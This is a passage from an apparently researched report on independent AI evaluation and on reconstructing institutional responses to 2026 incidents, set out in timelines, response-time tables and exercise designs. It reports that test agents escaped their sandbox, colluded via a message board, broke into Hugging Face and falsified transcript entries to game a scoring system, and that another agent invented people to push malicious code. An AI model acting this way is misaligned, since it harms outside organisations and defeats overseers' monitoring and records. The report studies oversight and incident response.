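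Readers can therefore examine and dispute the method behind the estimate of 1.9, but not the one behind the estimate of 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. These redacted parts matter most for predicting future progress. If AI caused the acceleration, better AI could cause more of it, whereas a burst of hiring is hard to repeat every year.

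METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to put it together. This makes the secrecy more of a problem, because the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

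On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. This is an important change from the terms of the 20 October review, which METR had agreed before the announcement. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

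OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work there for four months.
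- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.

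| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, employee-like access | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Payment | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed |
| Delay | The 5 November assessment came out a week after METR's work ended | OpenAI can ask for time to fix problems before publication |

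Some of OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than the table suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. If they find that the internal model deceives its users and the released models don't, the public won't learn of it from their report. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access.

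The same agreement has some good protections. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so giving it the findings is not the same as giving them to a regulator.

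Interviews are the weakest part of the arrangement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the rules. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an employee's mistaken remark from being published as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an accurate remark appears when Apollo has no other evidence for it.

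The rules also make confidential tips difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to do so if OpenAI must be involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what assessors are missing.

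OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its present access isn't comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues, correctly on the published terms, that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise.

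It is reasonable to delay publishing a security flaw that attackers could exploit, so that the company has time to fix it. Delay is harder to justify for a finding that staff ignored a rule, because publishing it creates no further danger. A fixed maximum delay, with extensions only for flaws that remain unfixed, would protect the company without letting it hold back findings until they are old news.

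### Independence and access to the evidence

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let qualified outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's November work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

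The argument for redaction is a serious one for research on acceleration. A detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would help competitors do the same, so publishing it could increase the risk METR was measuring. The argument is much weaker for other subjects. A competitor can't train a better model by learning that Anthropic's staff take two hours to respond to an alert or skipped a required review. Assessors should therefore expect a specific reason for each redaction, and readers should be more suspicious of redactions about supervision than about training methods.

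In September, before METR published its November assessment, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. She argued that assessors should therefore produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods in enough detail to test them, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards. Everyone could also judge the assessors, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

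Her last point applies to METR too. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for these assessments, although the companies let it use their models for free. But an assessor can be dependent in other ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat "No". He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

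Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but METR lacks their legal authority and needs an invitation. An assessor who depends on being invited back has a reason to soften criticism, even if nobody asks for that.

So far, METR hasn't seemed afraid to disagree with Anthropic. It criticised the company's survey in May, and in November it reported the redactions and the possibility that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. But outsiders can't check how much stronger the unredacted findings are, and another assessor might be less scrupulous. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has said that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A redacted study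 is difficult to repeat, so a second team with the same access would be a useful check on the first.

Mowshowitz also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report. A subpoena would prevent Anthropic from choosing who sees the findings, and a committee could read them in private without giving competitors the details. But the committee would need its own technical advisers, since METR and Anthropic's researchers found much of the evidence hard to interpret.

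## Reconstructing how institutions responded to real incidents

After a real incident, researchers use computer logs, messages and public statements to reconstruct whether anyone stopped it and how long they took. An assessor inside an AI developer can learn who is supposed to stop a dangerous test, but a reconstruction shows what people actually did. The findings are evidence about d, the chance in the risk chain that someone stops the harm.

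In an unusually well-documented case from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in a server that supplied them with software, then used leaked login details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get in.

### Building the timeline

The researcher first lists every relevant event with its time and source, using one time zone throughout. The sources should be independent of each other where possible, because organisations have reasons to describe their own response favourably. For example, on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had collected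 their evidence separately, and it pointed to the same culprit.

Dates published soon after an incident may need correcting. Hugging Face announced on Thursday July 16 that the attack had happened "earlier this week", which suggests Monday July 13 at the earliest. Fortune (2026) noted on July 24 that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had given the exact date. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates the first break-in to Saturday July 11.

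Agents can also falsify the records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents had planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts of their work. The false entries they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but logs stored where agents can't reach them are better evidence. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

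Next to each event, the researcher writes down who knew what. OpenAI's account gives the following timeline, in UTC:

| Date | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | One internal team notices this and sees agents leaving each other messages |
| June 27 | First alert, about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and find the agents' message board, but advise that the run need not stop |
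| July 5 | Second alert, after the software server fails | Staff find that agents had taken control of the server, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server | Leaders of incident response don't yet grasp the significance of the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | Hugging Face doesn't know whose agents were responsible |
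| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | OpenAI still doesn't know |
| July 19 | Third alert, about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff trace it to the hacking test and start shutting the test down |
| July 20 | OpenAI informs Hugging Face | Both companies know |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes a statement | The public knows |

Staff had found the message board by June 27, but more than a week later its importance still wasn't apparent to the leaders who needed to know. The last column shows this problem, which would be hidden in a list of events.

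OpenAI's monitoring also never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and staff discovered the connection while investigating it. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI that day, the company might have learned of the connection much later.

### Computing response times

Response times measure how long institutions take, from the start of an incident, to detect it, contain it, notify those affected and disclose it publicly. Counting from July 11, OpenAI took eight days to detect that something was wrong, nine to tell Hugging Face and ten to tell the public. Hugging Face announced the attack after five days, without knowing who was behind it.

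Containment is harder to date. The third alert came at 12:03 on July 19, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on July 25, and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. Containment therefore took between about five and a half hours and ten days after the alert, depending on whether it means starting to stop the tests or shutting down the last version.

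The choice of starting point matters even more:

| Clock starts | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face | Days until OpenAI told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26, when staff noticed forbidden internet access | about 55 | about 56 |
| June 27, first alert | 23 | 24 |
| July 5, second alert | 15 | 16 |
| July 11, break-in begins | 9 | 10 |
| July 16, Hugging Face's announcement | 4 | 5 |
| July 19, third alert | 1 | 2 |

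OpenAI's response looks prompt if measured from July 19 but slow if measured from June 27. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, which is correct if the week is counted from the end of the break-in.

These intervals measure different things. The nine days from July 11 show how long Hugging Face had to deal with an attacker it couldn't identify. The one day from July 19 shows how fast OpenAI acted once its staff were looking. The 23 days from June 27 are misleading as a notification time, because nobody could have told Hugging Face in June about a break-in that hadn't happened yet. For that alert, the 14 days OpenAI had to prevent the break-in are a more useful figure. A researcher should choose the starting point before calculating an interval, or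 publish several intervals and explain what each one measures.

### Judging decisions without hindsight

The researcher should judge each decision only on what the people making it knew or could easily have found out. The June 27 decision looks careless in hindsight, but the on-call staff had to judge an alert about network scanning during a test of hacking skills, when some scanning is to be expected.

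It helps to know how many similar alerts staff had received and how many had been harmless. If one alert in 200 comes before a serious incident, a rule to stop the test every time would cause 199 needless interruptions for each useful one. That might still be worthwhile if each interruption loses only a day's work. The researcher can also mix the June 27 evidence with evidence from harmless alerts and show it to experienced responders who don't know the outcome. If most of them would also have let the run continue, the fault probably lies in the rules or training rather than in one person's judgement. All three alerts came at a weekend, so the researcher should find out who was on duty and whether they had authority to stop a test.

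OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But part of the criticism does not depend on hindsight. The test was supposed to keep agents in separate, sealed environments, and on June 27 staff had evidence that this isolation had already failed, with agents communicating and using the server to reach other parts of the network.

The researcher then asks what a different choice would have changed. Stopping the run on June 27 might have led staff to the administrator accounts that agents had created on the server the day before. But it might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw that nobody had discovered.

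The decision to resume on July 7 mattered more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after that day. Keeping the tests paused would have prevented the attack on those dates, but a pause alone might only have postponed it, because the undiscovered flaw would have remained. OpenAI needed to use the pause to find out how the agents had been cooperating and to watch them more closely.

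OpenAI had another chance on July 17 to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that its own agents had taken over a server less than two weeks earlier. Searching the agents' records for Hugging Face's name would probably have revealed the link three days sooner, and might have prevented the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

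OpenAI has calculated that its current monitoring system, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next incident, because the company revised it after studying this one.

OpenAI's change to its escalation rules may be more important. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a rule like this had covered the June 27 alert, the run would have stopped, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also specifying who can decide to pause or end an activity. Outsiders could test the new rules by measuring how often staff meet the 30-minute limit, including at weekends.

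### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

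The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system, rather than to steal the answers.

The length of the investigation affected its quality. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but METR revised its findings substantially after each return visit. For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

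The researchers couldn't run the main model involved. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

The most important limit for a study of institutions was the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation process and its planned remedies. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the account of what staff knew and decided on June 27 and July 5 comes from OpenAI alone. Forlini points out that the report also leaves out the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents.

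OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions marked in the text.

Critics object that OpenAI decided what outsiders could investigate. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and that can bring in outside experts such as METR. A harsher critic could argue that METR should have rejected a scope that excluded the earlier training, in which agents first learned to leave each other messages.

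METR replies that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a hostile investigation could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. It acknowledges that this concern influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but stands by its conclusions. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

This is a good defence of accepting the invitation, since without METR the public would have had only the companies' accounts of what the agents did. But it also strengthens the critics' case for an investigator with legal powers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which it could do here. An assessor already embedded at OpenAI could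 at least have started sooner.

### Two other incidents in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer, who didn't work for AISI, stopped the attempt by refusing to approve the code.

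| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | July 11 | July 25 |
| First alert after it | July 19, 8 days later | July 28, 3 days later |
| From alert to shutdown | Over 5½ hours before staff began stopping the tests | About 1 hour to end all runs |
| Those affected informed | July 20, 9 days after the first action | GitHub, which hosted the project, by August 4, within 10 days |
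| Public disclosure | July 21, after 10 days | August 4, after 10 days |

AISI emphasises that it contained the incident in an hour, which is impressive, but it counts that hour from the alert. The two organisations took equally long to tell the public after the first harmful action. Cyber Daily dates AISI's announcement to August 4, a week after the alert. AISI may have had good reasons for the delay, since it was working with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

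AISI's account is also useful because it traces the problem to a decision made before the incident. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, which it considered an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. A timeline that began with the first alert would have left out both points. However, AISI wrote this account itself and was still discussing the scope of an independent review by METR when it published.

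In the third case, the delay was much longer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

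Based on the months alone, the delay was between 63 days (June 30 to September 1) and 121 days (June 1 to September 30). Even the shortest possible delay is seven times as long as Hugging Face's nine days.

The months alone don't establish whether OpenAI discovered the breach in June and told nobody, or failed to detect it until September. These failures need different remedies, so an investigator should establish when the first OpenAI employee knew, when that person told a manager, and when the company identified whose portal it was. The case also shows why companies and governments need to agree in advance on when to escalate an incident to another country.

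### How governments responded

Researchers can build the same kind of timeline for governments. Reuters (2026) reported that on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, a White House official said the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation. By then, lawmakers had proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

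Formal questions took longer. On September 10, 51 days after OpenAI's statement, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating the company. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate requests for information from Republicans and Democrats. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, where METR's president, Chris Painter, presented the findings about the agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear.

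A government's response is better measured by when officials first obtained evidence that the company hadn't volunteered, and when they first ordered the company to do something. Bills and hearings are easy to date but don't show that the government has changed anything.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand such evidence. It began an inquiry over the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). But the FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices,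 so it could find that a company misled customers about safety without deciding whether staff should have stopped a test.

A court case might also produce evidence. The campaign group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on September 29 for breaking the state's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the group could ask for internal records about the decisions on June 27 and July 5.

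At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that negligence and product-liability law might already apply to such incidents. Criminal law is harder to use, because prosecutors traditionally have to prove that a person intended the crime. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it wasn't careless. This would give companies a strong reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about those that nobody else has noticed, so it would work best alongside a duty to report.

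### Duties to report incidents

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to more exact deadlines. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved.

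California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

Counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25 and the 15-day deadline on August 4. OpenAI had published a statement by July 21, so it had ample time to meet either one. But both deadlines are counted from when the company finds out about an incident, so a company with poor monitoring could take three months to notice one and still report it on time. Regulators should also ask for the date of the first harmful action, and examine companies that repeatedly take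 a long time to notice incidents.

It is also doubtful whether these laws cover an incident like this one. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The one that might fit covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to falsify their own records, but mainly to fool a scoring system. The EU's rules cover models that a company has put on the market, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only. A clearer law would require companies to report any case where an agent enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the harm and whether or not the model is on sale.

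### What incident databases add

A single reconstruction can't show whether a failure is typical. Databases collect many incidents in a standard form, so researchers can look for patterns across companies. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major AI developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) scores incidents on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted task and on what it did to avoid detection. Both scores describe the agent, so a database also needs the dates of the first harmful action, detection, containment, notification and disclosure before researchers can use it to compare how institutions respond.

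Incident databases that depend on news coverage are useful for finding cases, but researchers should check the original records before coding any of them. For example, the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an AI-written entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. It combines incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so counting entries would undercount incidents. Its classification is also based on what a news article was about.

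Reported incidents, like banned accounts, are a biased sample, because someone has to detect each incident and then decide to make it public. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year. One detects eight and publishes them all, while the other detects two and publishes one. The more careful and open company appears eight times as dangerous. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised the concern that many agent incidents may never become public.

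Failed attacks are especially easy to miss, although they show which defences work. Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity firm Dragos told the same hearing about an attacker who used AI to try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Liu reports that Gaudette also said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively, so they might never notice a similar attempt.

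Response times in a database are also biased, because the slowest cases appear last. A database compiled in August 2026 would have included Hugging Face's nine-day wait but not the Medicare breach, which the Australian government hadn't yet heard about, so its average notification time would have been too short. Researchers can reduce this bias by leaving out the most recent months and revising older figures as late cases come in, but incidents that nobody detects will still be missing.

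Organisations can avoid some of these problems by reviewing all their agents' work, whether or not it triggered an alert. After its incident, AISI checked all 122 runs of the test and found unauthorised actions in 10. Because it checked every run, it could calculate a true rate, about 8%. That rate applies only to a test with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

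## Exercises that test a response before an incident

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they get a severe alert about it and can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An organisation doesn't have to wait for another incident to find out whether a rule like this works. It can test the rule in four ways:

| Kind of test | What happens | What it can reveal about the rule | What it misses |
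|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | The people responsible talk through a scenario and take its decisions under time pressure | Whether they agree on who can order a pause | Whether the order would work |
| Working drill | Staff carry out the steps on real systems at an announced time | How long it takes to stop every agent, and which tools fail | Whether anyone would have noticed the alert |
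| Unannounced test | Staff get a realistic alert during ordinary work | Whether the person on duty on a Sunday notices and acts | Most decisions by senior managers, because it is hard to stage a whole crisis in secret |
| Paper test | Researchers apply the written rule to past cases | Whether the rule would have covered them | Whether staff would follow it |

A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to involve senior people, but it lets them assume that their orders will work. A manager announces that the company is stopping a test of AI agents, and the discussion moves on. In an operational exercise, an engineer who tries to carry out that order might discover that the shutdown tool needs a login from a server that the agents have taken over. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for both tabletop and operational exercises on AI incidents.

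### Designing a tabletop exercise

The exercise needs an objective that a team can fail to meet, such as warning another company within 90 minutes of learning that an agent has broken into its systems. "Improve readiness" is too vague because no result would clearly count as failure.

The people who would have authority in a real incident should take part in the exercise themselves, including the deputies who cover weekends. If a junior analyst plays the head of security, the exercise shows what the analyst would do rather than what the head of security would do.

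The organisers release new information in pieces, called injects, at the same times for every team. Some injects should be ambiguous or wrong, as early reports of real incidents often are. A notetaker records each decision, who made it, when, and what the team knew at the time.

Observers who don't work for any of the participants then score the decisions. They need to agree beforehand on what counts as a decision. For example, telling a named engineer to stop the test counts, but saying "we should probably stop the test" doesn't.

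In this invented example, two teams at an AI developer face the same scenario. At 10:00 they get an alert about unusual traffic from a test, and at 10:30 a log shows that an agent has used another company's login details. A team earns two points for each step it takes on time, one for each step it takes late and none for a step it never takes.

| Step | Deadline | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
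| Puts one person in charge | 10:15 | 10:05 (2) | 12:20 (1) |
| Asks for the agent's records | 10:30 | 10:10 (2) | 10:25 (2) |
| Orders an engineer to stop the test | 11:00 | 10:40 (2) | 13:40 (1) |
| Warns the other company | 12:00 | 11:20 (2) | 14:05 (1) |
| Writes down its reasons | 15:00 | Never (0) | 14:30 (2) |
| **Total** | | **8** | **7** |

The totals are nearly equal, but Team B let the agent run three hours longer. An organisation should therefore look at the times as well as the points. The times also help to explain the delay. Team B had the crucial log at 10:30 but nobody in charge until 12:20, so the company should make clearer who takes charge. It would need the observers' notes to find out why the new leader then took another 80 minutes.

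### What exercise records can predict

*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 people, mostly students, in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each team played an organisation's incident response staff for about 90 minutes. An online platform delivered the injects (scripted events) and recorded every action and email with a timestamp. The researchers looked for factors that predicted whether a team completed each of up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious internet address.

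The researchers first tested whether teams did better when their emails showed the kind of thinking that the task required. Three people coded the emails on a six-level scale from education research, which runs from remembering facts to creating something new. A mismatch could occur when a task required a team to decide whether to notify the national cybersecurity agency, but the team's emails only asked for more facts. The researchers scored the mismatch from 0 to 2, and each extra point was associated with 35% lower odds of completing the milestone (odds ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.90). The emails' level on the scale didn't predict success once the researchers accounted for the mismatch.

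The mismatch and the level of the emails together explained only about 4% of the variation in results, so they are a weak guide to how a team will do. The researchers gave the worst mismatch score to the 68 of 340 cases that had no email, although most of these involved simple tasks that didn't require one.

They also trained statistical models to predict success and measured them by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen completed milestone higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

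| Information given to the model | AUC on teams it hadn't seen |
|---|---|
| Level of thinking in the emails | 0.54 |
| Wording of the emails and logs | 0.73 |
| Counts and times from the logs | 0.73 |
| Wording, counts and times together | 0.80 |

Adding the level of thinking to the best model didn't improve it. Ordinary records therefore contain useful information about how a team is doing, and organisers should keep them. But most of the strongest predictors were abstract numerical features of the emails' wording, which a trainer can't easily turn into advice. The records also cover the period when the team was working on the milestone, so the model may partly be detecting success rather than predicting it. The study can't show that changing how teams write would help them, or that teams that do well in an exercise also do well in a real incident.

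### Published exercises on AI crises

Published AI exercises have mostly recorded what participants said rather than how quickly or well they decided. The American research institute RAND has run several series of exercises in which participants advise a government during an imaginary crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading around the world.

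All four groups wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, participants wanted to prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to contain them. They also looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised.

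The scenario withheld the attacker's identity, so participants were bound to ask about it. The more useful finding is that a government that blamed the wrong country might antagonise one whose help it needed. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and one group of 12 included just one, so most of the decisions came from people who had never held the authority they were exercising.

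*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a second series with more participants, 119 across ten exercises. In its scenario, called Viral Uplift, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Participants thought better biological surveillance and early warning were the most important capabilities to develop. But a pandemic scenario makes early warning look important, so their ranking can't show whether it deserves more money than defences against cyberattacks.

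*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Then a rival model appeared that anyone could download, so controlling the first developer was no longer enough.

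Officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The scenario seems to have built in much of that reliance, but the debate arose in the officials' own discussion and is better evidence of a real weakness.

All these findings are impressions, not measurements of how well a government would respond. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in spring 2025, and it describes its findings as preliminary. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that American lawmakers also took part in an exercise on how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan.

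Companies have published even less. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios and that Anthropic declined to comment. Curi also reports that the industry's planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which wouldn't show whether a company could contain an incident.

More useful evidence may come from finance. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers have approved tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks against banks. *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of financial firms' resilience. The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber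 incidents. If the organisers publish how long decisions took, outsiders will be able to judge the responses on more than the participants' opinions.

### Testing escalation rules on past incidents

The European officials wanted to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a crisis. A rule for this can be tested on paper before anyone relies on it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten past incidents.

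An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, such as military use?
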